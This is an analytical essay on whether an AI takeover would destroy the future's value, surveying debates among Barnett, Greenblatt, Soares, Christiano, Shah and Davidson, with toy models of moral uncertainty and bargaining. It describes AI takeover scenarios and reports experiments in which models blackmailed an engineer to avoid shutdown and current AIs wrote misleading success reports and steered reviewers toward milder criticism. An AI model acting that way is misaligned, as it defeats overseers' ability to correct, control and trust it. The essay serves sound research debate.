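Bargaining early can help altruists, as the example of comforts and galaxies showed, but a bad early decision may be impossible to reverse. Suppose the first treaty on space gave each galaxy to whoever reached it first and banned resale. People who later discovered a much better use for distant galaxies could not buy them, even from owners who cared little about them.

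Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists developments that could make decisions permanent within the lifetimes of people alive today, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, and the first people who never die. MacAskill, who wrote the essay, expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) over how valuable the future will be. He attributes most of that third to things other than extinction or AI takeover.

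A lock-in may be temporary at first. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenched power can lead to a longer one. For example, a world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to develop surveillance that kept it secure for the next hundred.

Robin Hanson doubts that any such regime could last forever. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he notes that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the claim that a regime could last forever, but it gives little reassurance about the first billion years.

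The opposite danger is that evolutionary forces shape the future without anyone deliberately choosing it. Forethought points out that this could happen even if nearly everyone held the same moral view. Suppose every group would like to spend half its resources on good lives, but groups that spend everything on expansion double their territory twice as often. If all groups start with equal territory, then after the expanders have doubled ten times, the others have doubled five times and hold only a thirty-second as much. Every group might prefer a deal to slow down, but a single group that refused could overtake the rest. Ideas can compete in a similar way, so a false belief that spreads easily could mislead people who have good values.

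Preventing this kind of competition probably requires an authority to restrain it, which brings back the risk of lock-in. Hanson criticises MacAskill for wanting enough central power to pause change for a while and limit competition between values. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a related criticism of viatopia, MacAskill's name for a society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. It argues that such proposals sound liberal but "risk illiberalism when implemented", and that adapting existing liberal institutions would be better than designing radical new ones. Adapting existing institutions would be safer if they can change quickly enough, which is uncertain if AI speeds up every other kind of change.

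### How MacAskill's estimate changed

After *What We Owe the Future* (2022), some of the arguments about altruism and trade led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value if humanity survives from below 1% of its potential to nearly 10%. He then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, when he and Moorhouse analysed those arguments in more depth. They still don't think a mostly great future is likely, even without the obstacles described here, and they warn that threats could make futures with trade worse than extinction.

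An average this low is very sensitive to bad outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 90% chance of one worth 0.01 (these numbers are illustrative, not MacAskill's). The expected value is about 0.1. If 5 of those 90 percentage points go instead to a future worth −1, the expected value falls to about 0.05. If 10 do, it falls to roughly zero.

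## Whether a misaligned AI would care about others or have anyone to bargain with

If humanity can expect only 5% to 10% of the value it could achieve, an AI takeover destroys much of that expected value only if the AI would do worse. The fifth premise is that it would, because a misaligned AI would have few altruistic aims and nobody it needed to bargain with. Both reasons are disputed.

### Barnett's case for unaligned AIs

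In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett asks what a total utilitarian would lose if AIs with other aims replaced humans. He considers whether these AIs would be less likely than humans to be conscious, or less likely to fill the universe with conscious beings on purpose, and finds only weak reasons to expect either.

Many people believe that octopuses and humans are both conscious, though their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different brains, it is probably not a rare accident. Most theories of consciousness also describe information processing that a machine could do, whatever its goals. Barnett adds that even an AI that only wants paperclips might feel satisfaction when it makes one. He compares it to a person who wants a luxury watch, whose pleasure in getting it might matter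 morally even though the watch itself doesn't.

Barnett thinks humans have so little desire to create conscious beings on purpose that an AI could easily match them. Few humans are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people rarely express a strong wish to add conscious beings to the world, and when they do add them, it is most often to use them, as when they breed animals for meat. Many people also want to leave nature as it is, while an AI without that preference might cover the same land with data centres that run vast numbers of happy minds.

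Barnett expects AIs to absorb human ideas about what is valuable, because they learn from human writing. He accepts that an AI could understand these ideas without caring about them. But he thinks that if AIs are conscious, some of them would naturally care about conscious experience, as humans and other animals do.

Barnett also asks critics to name a difference between humans and AIs that would make AIs less likely to create value. Suppose digital copies of human brains ran the future. Some humans are utilitarians, so some of the copies would be too, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to AIs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a copied brain starts with a particular person's values, and the dispute is about whether an AI would start with anything similar.

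Barnett thinks a future with unaligned AIs would be worse by his own standards. When another commenter pressed him for numbers, he said unaligned AIs built tomorrow would be 15% as valuable as aligned ones. But he cares especially about people alive now, their relationships and their present values, so this figure isn't an estimate of what a total utilitarian would lose.

### Greenblatt's fourfold estimate

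Greenblatt replies that possible selfishness gives no reason to prefer either humans or AIs, since both may spend most of their resources on themselves. The side effects of selfish spending likewise apply to both. In his view, the comparison depends on the part of each population that is altruistic and thinks carefully about morality. He expects thoughtful humans to end up close to his own roughly utilitarian views, and AIs to end up further away.

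In one comment, he estimated that human control is perhaps four times better than AI control. In another discussion, he put the value of a future run by AIs that had taken over at 10–30% of one under human control. If human altruists produce 0.1 of the best possible value, then AI control would produce 0.025 at the fourfold ratio. The loss of 0.075 is enormous, equivalent to 1.5 billion galaxies used perfectly. But a quarter of the value would survive, whereas treating takeover as extinction implies that none would.

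Greenblatt listed his reasons roughly in order of importance. The first is that an AI may learn to do whatever scores well in training and could form bizarre aims along the way. Its values might be so alien that caring about experience would seem strange to it. Developers will also train AIs for narrow commercial purposes, which could leave the AIs with many highly specific habits that generalise badly.

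Another reason is that AI training can produce much more specific drives than evolution could. A genome holds too little information to specify a person's values precisely, so evolution had to rely on drives that people could easily develop in many environments. Greenblatt thinks empathy may partly result from this limit, which AI training doesn't have. He also mentions that an AI might work only with similar AIs during training and so never learn to value a variety of experiences.

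Barnett had an answer to most of these. He pointed out that children also learn to say what adults reward. He also argued that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, which is hardly a utilitarian aim, while companies select AIs for pleasing customers. He found GPT-4 far more interested in making others happy than most people are. Greenblatt replied that evolution did make people care about themselves, their families and their tribes, and that utilitarianism is a natural extension of that concern to everyone.

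Greenblatt admitted that the list was not very strong, but he found it sufficient as a whole. He said developers could remove some of these problems fairly easily by training AIs to be good successors to humanity. His estimate is for AIs without that training.

Another commenter argued, without relying on any theory of how minds acquire values, that AIs that seize power are likely to have worse values than AIs in general. Developers will train AIs to be obedient and not to take power from humans, so if an AI takes over anyway, they evidently had little control over its values. A takeover is also easier for an AI that is willing to lie, steal and kill.

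A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 90% of advanced AIs have good values and each has a 0.1% chance of taking over, while the other 10% have odd values and each has a 5% chance. Then only about 15% of the AIs that take over would have good values. The effect would be weaker if humans gradually handed over control, because an AI would not need to break any rules to end up in charge.

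### Whether humans would agree only with each other

Greenblatt's estimate depends on humans agreeing with each other more than they agree with AIs. He still thinks a future he controlled would be about three times as good as one under general human control. By his standards, moving from his control to humanity's therefore loses about two thirds of the value, and moving from humanity's to an AI's loses three quarters of what remains.

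In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill challenge the idea that humans would converge with each other but not with AIs. They argue that if there were moral facts that any capable mind could discover, AIs might discover them too. Humans might not act on these facts, because the truth might strike most people as alien, and they could refuse to learn it, or learn it and not care.

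If there are no such facts, people can agree only through the preferences they share, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think these are far too weak to produce agreement. Two people who both come to believe that only happiness matters still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best, including experiences no human has had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare agreeing on all of this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

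People also differ in how they would reflect. Some would give up a strong intuition for a simpler theory, and others would keep the intuition. People's agreement today is therefore weak evidence that they would still agree after long reflection. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

This argument is a stronger challenge to the size of Greenblatt's loss than to his ranking. Suppose humans and AIs would both spend 10% of resources on their own idea of the good. By one thoughtful person's standards, other humans' projects have a value density of 0.01 and the AIs' projects 0.0025. Human control is still four times better, but it produces only 0.001, and losing it to AIs costs 0.00075. To get a large loss, thoughtful humans have to agree closely. To get a fourfold difference, they only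 have to agree a little more with each other than with AIs. (The next section covers a simple model by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, that makes a related point.)

### Soares's more pessimistic view

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects a misaligned AI to create almost nothing of value. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he says he would welcome a future full of strange minds having strange kinds of fun, so his pessimism doesn't come from caring only about humans. He thinks concern for all sentient beings is a human value that other intelligent minds need not share.

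He illustrates this with an AI that burns the biosphere for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets perform elaborate dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training, but neither they nor the AI feels anything, and nobody is left to watch. The shows are complex and no two are alike, so an AI can have complicated aims, vaguely based on humans, and still produce nothing worth having. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) adds that such an AI would probably prevent other civilisations from arising in its part of the universe.

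Soares disagrees most sharply with Barnett about consciousness. He thinks it arose in humans through accidents of evolution that AI training is unlikely to repeat. If people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, he would give about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious, though he calls his numbers rough. He argues that an agent can be powerful without feeling anything, and imagines a machine that would overcome every obstacle without thinking, by taking random actions and resetting time whenever the universe doesn't end up full of paperclips.

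The example shows that getting results doesn't logically require experience. But nobody can build a machine that resets time. Real AIs have to model the world and make plans, and some theories link consciousness to abilities like these. The example therefore gives little evidence about whether the AIs people are likely to build would be conscious.

For a total utilitarian, Soares and Greenblatt differ less than their tone suggests. If human altruists would produce a value of 0.1, the loss is nearly 0.1 on Soares's view and 0.075 on Greenblatt's. On Barnett's view, there could be no loss, or even a gain.

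### Whether an AI might care about humans a little

Christiano replied to Soares that an AI might care enough about humans to leave them alive, and he rejected the claim that it would care so little that it would use them for their atoms. He did not dispute that concern for others must have a cause, and he still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

Christiano meant a very small amount of concern, enough for a powerful agent to make a trivial effort to help weaker creatures get what they want. Humans have at least this much. He thinks they would spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weak creatures' preferences, even though they would kill a cow when it helped them achieve something else. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way. Since humans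 are the only example of minds this capable, he found it strange to be so sure that AIs would be a million times less kind.

Yudkowsky had listed about ten features of human history that encouraged kindness, such as the need to trade favours. Christiano thought this list supported his view, because if many unrelated things can make a mind kinder, AIs will probably have some of them, or others like them. For example, AIs learn to imitate humans, and their developers reward them for being kind.

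Christiano was impressed by one opposing argument. Evolution shaped human motives before people were clever enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, while developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. He thought this continued training would remove kindness only if being kind made an AI do worse in training.

Soares answered that there are many ways to care about weaker creatures and that most of them would turn out badly for humans. An AI might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people survived their own wishes. Or it might prefer to improve people according to its own taste. He doubted that even humans have the simple kind of concern Christiano described. He would rather spend $5 on helping all fish become creatures that understood friendship than on giving them what they wanted.

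Christiano thought most people would ask the creatures first, and would try something else or leave them alone if the creatures hated the plan. By the end of the exchange, Soares had become somewhat more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and distort them instead of killing them. He gave this outcome a probability of at least one in 1,000.

Soares and Yudkowsky develop the argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish an AI that has all human values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of those values. The first might give humans a small but pleasant part of the universe, but the second might not. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the desire for novelty could repeat the same "best" day forever. An AI's aims would also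 affect each other, so an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might still change it to suit its other aims, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that torture their hosts.

One commenter asked why an AI that was slightly kind would not also slightly enjoy power or an enemy's suffering, as humans can. Christiano doubted that training would reward spite. The commenter suggested that it might if developers trained AIs to compete with each other or tried to teach them a sense of justice.

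An AI that cared slightly about people might still kill them if sparing them set back its other goals too much. Another commenter estimated that leaving Earth alone would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month, which Christiano thought was roughly right. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives another reason an AI might not spare people, which is that survivors could build a rival superintelligence.

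The debate over slight concern matters a great deal to people alive today, because even a trillionth of the 10<sup>22</sup> reachable stars is ten billion stars, more than one for every living person. A total utilitarian, however, would say the same gift achieves at most a trillionth of the possible value. So even if Christiano is right about slight concern, the altruistic share after a takeover could still be close to zero. Barnett needs the much stronger claim that AIs would spend about as large a share on the good as humans would.

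### What current models show

Developers now deliberately try to give AIs good values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI, Claude, to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. These efforts weaken the comparison with evolution, which no one directed towards making humans kind. Human concepts are also available to a language model from the start, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have shaped them to pursue.

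Trained values matter for the far future only if they carry over to situations unlike those in training. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. Training older Claude models on examples similar to the test improved their behaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

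Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that explanations of values can change what a model learns from later examples. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models fine-tuned on the same examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications, so the same good behaviour in training is compatible with different values. The result also supports Barnett's expectation that ideas in an AI's training text can shape its aims.

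The effect doesn't always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. Documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI called these early negative results and remained hopeful about other versions of the method.

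In ordinary work on hard tasks, current AIs also sometimes write reports that convince reviewers they have succeeded when they haven't, according to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Some of these reports fooled AI reviewers that had been told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. AIs also sometimes give their reviewers instructions that lead to milder criticism. This behavior fits Greenblatt's worry that AIs learn to do whatever scores well, but it doesn't show what an AI would do with a galaxy.

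These findings give some reason to expect future AIs to have human moral ideas, but they are very weak evidence about an AI that has seized power. None of the models in these experiments had the chance to reshape the world or had spent the equivalent of centuries reconsidering its aims. An AI that took over would also have done what its developers tried hardest to prevent. The better their methods usually work, the more likely it is that they failed on an AI that took over.

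### Contracts before a takeover

An AI that does not care about humans might still make a deal with them if they had something to offer. Humans have a lot to offer before a takeover, because they control the computers, the courts and the off-switch. Barnett, drawing on work by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, suggests giving AIs that can plan and act on their own some of the legal rights of adults, such as the right to own property, make contracts and bring legal claims.

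Barnett expects the first misaligned agents to be too weak to take over the world. If such an agent wants paperclips and has no rights, it can get them only by deceiving people, escaping or persuading them to free it. If it can earn money, it can buy paperclips openly, and breaking the law would risk a shutdown that interrupted its purchases. He thinks most unusual aims would give an AI similar reasons to cooperate, except aims that are destructive in themselves, such as a desire to steal for its own sake.

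One commenter objected that an AI will want to break the law, whatever the law is. For example, an AI with property might get even more paperclips by secretly starting a pandemic and profiting from the aftermath. The commenter thought that people mostly obey rules because they want to fit in, and that AIs may have no such desire. Barnett thought people obey rules because cheating usually fails. If Barnett is right, contracts protect humans only as long as someone can catch and punish an AI that breaks them.

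Barnett also cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents go to war because bargaining breaks down, not simply because they want different things. The commenter replied that a bargain can be terrible for the weaker side. As AIs became stronger and needed humans less, they could demand more in return for peace. Eventually they might offer humans a painless death in exchange for not resisting, and both sides might prefer even that to a war.

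The terms of a deal with an AI depend partly on how risk-averse it is. Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with MacAskill describes a proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse, so that a misaligned one would prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources linearly, it will refuse any deal that gives it less than 20% of all resources. If its benefit is the square root of its share, it will accept anything above 4%, because √0.04 is 0.2.

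If its chance of success rises to 90%, even the risk-averse AI will want more than 81%. Humans therefore have to make the deal while the AI is weak, and they need a way to enforce it once the AI is strong. Risk aversion is also a trained value, so like any other trained value, it has to persist in new situations.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs a permanent right to own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they need to exist. It argues that even superintelligent AIs would have reasons to keep such an agreement, because it would protect them from each other as well as from humans.

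Some experts worry that rights like these would stop people from switching off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights conflict all the time, and that the ways legal systems balance them could also settle conflicts between humans and AIs. Such balancing fits better with rights that a court can limit than with ownership that nobody can take away. Both proposals still need courts that AIs cannot ignore.

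If a contract did hold, humans and AIs would each control part of the future. For example, if humans kept 10% of all resources and used a tenth of that altruistically, altruists would start with 1% of all resources. They could trade with AIs as well as with other humans, and an AI that wanted only one kind of resource might give them its other resources for little in return.

### Many AIs with different aims

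After a takeover, humans would have little left to sell. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly…* includes the argument that if an AI places no value on human welfare, only trade, threats or compromise could make it treat people well, and a superintelligence would have no need to respond to any of them. (Whether humans could gain some influence through simulations comes up under "Simulations as a way to bargain with an AI that has taken over".)

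But the AIs might have to bargain with each other. If thousands of them with different aims divided up the galaxies, they could gain from trade for the same reasons as humans. Forethought's model of moral public goods would apply to them too. If each AI valued happy minds a thousandth as much as its own projects, any group of more than 1,000 with equal shares would gain by funding happy minds together, like the galaxy owners in the earlier example. If enough AIs cared slightly about experience, that concern could have an enormous effect even though no AI would act on it alone.

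This requires AIs that own resources separately, want different things for themselves and share a little concern for something good. A million copies of one model would probably have the same aims, and so nothing to trade. If the AIs shared a taste for something like Soares's puppet shows, their agreement would fund those instead of something good.

Peace among AIs need not include humans either. The commenter who objected to Barnett's proposal pointed out that AIs could all gain by agreeing to take whatever humans owned. The AIs could respect each other's property for the reasons given in *Against Coercion* and still leave humans with none.

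Humans would do better if at least one powerful AI represented them. If each of 100 independently developed AIs had a 5% chance of caring about human interests, the chance that at least one did would be more than 99%. But if all 100 were copies of one model, the chance would be only 5%. For AIs that learned from similar data by similar methods, it would be somewhere in between.

The cause of the misalignment would matter too. The discussion of slight niceness suggests that AIs misaligned by commercial pressure and a race between companies are more likely to keep some concern for human welfare alongside their other aims. AIs whose aims were unrelated to what anyone tried to teach them might have none. A representative would also need power of its own, because an AI that controlled nothing would have no more to offer than the humans themselves. An AI that cared about humans and controlled 5%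 of the galaxies could use them to help people, or trade some of them for better treatment of people elsewhere.

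## Diversity of values as protection against moral error

People in the past were confident about moral views that now look terrible, such as the defence of slavery, and people today may be making mistakes just as bad. Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is correct, or which one people would endorse after reflection. One way to hedge against it is to have many value systems share the future, because the right one is then more likely to control part of it than if a single mind decides everything. The hedge works only if someone with a share holds the right view and a small share is worth having.

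### A million possible values

Rohin Shah proposed a toy model while debating Barnett about unaligned AIs. In the model, a million different sets of values fit the moral concepts humans use. Humans hold 1,000 of these sets, including Shah's. An AI that serves humanity gives each of the 1,000 equal weight, so Shah's values get 1/1,000 of the total.

An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the same million. If it ends up with S sets of values, there is an S in 1,000,000 chance that Shah's are among them, in which case they get 1/S of the weight. Their expected weight is

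(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000.

S cancels out, so it makes no difference whether the AI has one set of values or 500. Shah's values do a thousand times better under human control because he already knows that at least one human, himself, holds them.

Someone who has no idea which of the million sets of values is right can't assume that the humans' 1,000 include it. If those 1,000 were also a random draw, they would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the right values, which would then get 1/1,000 of the weight, so their expected weight would be a millionth, the same as under the AI. In the model, humans therefore do better than the AI only if they are more likely than chance to hold the right values. Even a 10% chance that some human holds them would give them an expected weight of 1/10,000, which is 100 times their expected weight under the AI.

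Barnett asked whether Shah was equally worried about new generations of humans. Nobody knows what they will value either, and utilitarianism hardly existed 500 or 1,000 years ago, so it may be fragile. If this kind of change in values is so bad, Barnett argued, the best way to preserve present values might be to keep alive the people who hold them.

Shah agreed that it would be bad if future generations came to glorify war and slavery. But he expected their values to be closer to his than an AI's would be, because he shares far more background with them. This doesn't require values to be genetic, since some may suit many human cultures but not AI cultures. He also expected people to shape values more deliberately once advanced AI made that possible. He thought anyone who wanted their values to last would do much better to spread them than to keep people alive.

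The faster and longer values drift, the stronger Barnett's reply is. Suppose that in every generation, each of the 1,000 human sets of values has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one from the million. After 10 generations, Shah's values still have about 600 times as much expected weight as under the AI. After 100 generations, they have about seven times as much, and after 200 the advantage is almost gone. So the reply is strong if values drift for thousands of years, but weak if people settle them within a few generations.

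The two also disagreed about whether an AI's values would resemble a random draw. Barnett compared utilitarianism to building pyramids, a simple idea that many kinds of civilisation might come across. Shah thought that some humans are utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and that AIs would on average have fewer of the traits that lead people to utilitarianism.

### When a share is better than a lottery ticket

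Suppose 1,000 views have an equal claim to the future. Their supporters could divide it equally, or hold a lottery and let the winners decide everything.

On a linear view, a thousandth of the resources produces a thousandth of the possible value. A 1 in 1,000 chance of getting everything has the same expected value, so sharing only removes the risk. On a satiable view, a thousandth of the resources might produce 90% of the possible value. A 1 in 1,000 chance of getting everything would then have an expected value of only 0.1% of the possible value, assuming the future is worthless on that view whenever another view wins.

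Diminishing returns favour sharing over a lottery for the same reason they favour compromise over a fight for control. If value grows with the square root of a view's share, for example, sharing equally among 1,000 views scores about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a lottery.

Sharing also helps people with linear views if they can trade. If they start with a thousandth of the resources and end up with a tenth by buying galaxies that others don't want, sharing is worth 0.1 to them, or 100 times as much as the lottery, whose winner has nobody to trade with.

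Shah's model can be combined with this comparison to separate the benefits of sharing power from the benefits of keeping humans in control. The table gives expected scores, without trade, for a view that is among the humans' 1,000:

| Who decides | Linear view | Satiable view |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with 1,000 sets of values, equal shares | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| One of those humans, chosen at random | 0.001 | 0.001 |
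| AIs with 1,000 random sets of values, equal shares | 0.000001 | 0.0009 |
| One AI with random values | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

On the linear view, concentrating power loses no value in expectation, while replacing humans with AIs loses 99.9% of it. On the satiable view, giving all power to one human is almost as bad as handing the future to 1,000 different AIs. Hedging is therefore a reason to divide power among many minds rather than give it to one. It is a reason to prefer humans to AIs only if humans are more likely to hold the right values or if their values are more varied.

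### The moral parliament

Philosophers have studied a similar problem for individuals: how someone should act if they are unsure which moral theory is correct. Nick Bostrom proposed an answer in a blog post, *Moral Uncertainty Towards a Solution* (2009). The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote to decide what the person should do.

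To stop a majority from winning every vote, Bostrom has the delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even the largest party then has a reason to bargain with small ones. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, which avoids the risk of a random result that almost nobody wanted.

Suppose someone thinks total utilitarianism has a 10% chance of being right and egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own good, has a 90% chance. The utilitarian delegates can concede most issues in return for getting their way on the few that matter most to them. Bostrom suggests that this person might donate part of their income to reducing existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

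Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare the parliament with simpler rules. In their example, Kira is choosing dinner and divides her belief between four views:

- 40% that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie she would enjoy most
- 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, which favours linguine with clams
- 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, which favours lentil curry
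- 20% that eating pork is always wrong, which allows the clams or the curry

If Kira follows the view she finds most probable, she eats the pie, although she thinks there is a 60% chance that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the clams. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

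The paper contrasts its method with Random Dictator, which picks one voter by lottery and gives that voter full control. Delegates in the paper's method also face a lottery, but they bargain first, so they may all vote for a compromise.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a version of the Nash bargaining solution described earlier. With two theories, it selects the option that maximises

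(u₁ − d₁)<sup>p₁</sup> × (u₂ − d₂)<sup>p₂</sup>,

where u is an option's score on each theory, d is the score if talks fail, and p is the theory's probability. Suppose there are only two options, each scoring 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, and failed talks score 0 on both. The solution is then the same lottery that Random Dictator would hold. With equal probabilities, the expected score is 0.5 on each theory. If someone finds a third option that scores 0.7 on both, the bargain selects it whenever each theory has a probability between 30% and 70%. The benefit comes from finding a good compromise, as with hybrid goods, and a lottery between rulers gives nobody a reason to look for one.

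A simpler approach is to divide resources between theories and use each share as its theory recommends. *The Property Rights Approach to Moral Uncertainty* develops this idea, which closely resembles giving each value system its own galaxies. But dividing resources without bargaining can waste them. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine that Jane is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which opposes creating new people. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects cancel out. Both theories rank buying malaria nets above that result, so she should spend all the money on nets, much as the supporters of rival gun charities should both give to Oxfam.

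Some decisions can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flood that threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while partly blocking both kills them all. If nobody blocks anything, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive, which is nearly as good as the best option whether or not a giraffe matters more than a canary. Similarly, a civilisation can't satisfy people who want to wait by sending out half of an irreversible first wave of space probes.

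Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If it considers decisions one at a time, it can also make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series. Deciding everything at once would avoid this but be far too complicated. In an earlier version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one version of the main rival method, which averages an option's scores across theories, weighted by their probabilities. The published version leaves open which is better.

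A world of many people also differs from a moral parliament because a theory's influence depends on how many people hold it and how rich and powerful they are, rather than on how plausible it is. A theory that deserves a 10% probability might have one supporter in a million. Ordinary human diversity is therefore a crude hedge against moral error, and people could improve it by setting aside resources for plausible theories that have few supporters.

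### Bad values also get a share

If 1,000 value systems share the future, some of them may be cruel. Suppose each controls an equal share of resources. The supporters of one view are right and use their share perfectly, the supporters of ten views do as much harm per unit of resources as the best use does good, and the rest do neither good nor harm. If a future that puts all its resources to the best use is worth 1, this one is worth 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.009.

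If good and harm both add up linearly, a lottery has the same expected value as sharing, because it gives the cruel groups a 1% chance of controlling everything. On other views, sharing can be much worse. If any torture ruins a future, sharing with ten groups of torturers makes ruin certain, while the lottery makes it only 1% likely. Sharing makes some good and some harm certain, so it helps when the first small amount of good matters most and hurts when the first small amount of harm does.

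One answer is to divide resources but restrict what people can do with them. A commenter on dividing resources between moral theories suggested letting a large majority either vote to stop fringe groups from doing things others find harmful or pay them to stop. Making people compensate anyone who objects to their choices works less well, because a fringe group that found everyone else's choices extremely harmful could collect far too much.

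The reasons for hedging against moral error favor banning the worst uses of the future over giving each owner unlimited control of their share, because most moral views condemn deliberate torture. But the ban has to be narrow, or a majority could use it to suppress a correct but unpopular view.

### One human ruler or one AI

A takeover by one person removes most of this protection, just as a takeover by one AI does. In Shah's model, a randomly chosen human ruler is still a thousand times better in expectation than a random AI. But people who seize power are not a random sample, and developers try to give AIs good values. Davidson takes both points into account when comparing human and AI rulers.

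He expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person does. But he is much less certain about AIs' values than about people's, which matters because a takeover is evidence that the ruler's values are worse than average.

AIs can be better than humans on average and still make worse rulers after a takeover, as a made-up example shows. Suppose moral character follows a bell curve in each group, and only those who score below −2 would seize power. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Among those who seize power, humans then average about −2.4 and AIs about −3.6. But if humans also had a standard deviation of 3, the humans who seize power would average about −3.8, slightly worse than the AIs.

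Davidson thinks a picture like this exaggerates the case against AI. Whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for the law and for other people's freedom than on how good their long-term goals are. If an AI takes over, its developers failed to make it accept human control, but they may have done better at teaching it what to value. He also thinks human character varies enormously, and that people who seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. They may also be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI. Even a secure ruler, who would have less practical reason to mistreat people, might do so out of cruelty.

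Davidson also expects an AI capable of seizing the world to avoid disastrous mistakes, for example in dealing with threats, although a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he calls his note rough. His main doubt about AIs is that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward productivity more than kindness.

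Several commenters disagreed. One doubted that humans would even recognise the goals an AI picked up in training, and thought an AI ruler was much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants that. Another replied that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, but a ruler who could replace everyone with AI companions might kill nearly all of humanity, as an indifferent AI might. The first commenter still saw a large difference, since survivors might one day build a better world.

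Another commenter pointed out that work on alignment matters most when it only just succeeds or fails. An AI that developers nearly managed to align would probably keep more human values than the average AI that takes over. This supports Davidson's conclusion in the cases that people can most easily affect.

A person or an AI with sole power might still be uncertain about morality, and could consult an imagined moral parliament and divide the galaxies between several plausible views. But this protects against moral error only as long as the ruler wants it to, and people willing to seize the world are probably less likely than most to doubt their own judgement.

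### How alike AI models are

A takeover by many AIs would preserve more protection against moral error than a takeover by one, but only if the AIs had different values. Research on current models gives some reason to doubt that they would.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 questions with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1 and randomly paired answers to different questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' answers to the same question averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

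Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to different questions were a poor comparison. Two answers to the same question typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and format. Some sameness remained after the researchers allowed for this. Pairs of answers in the original study were two to three times as likely to score above 0.8 as pairs that expressed different ideas. But the original study had not measured how similar people's answers were.

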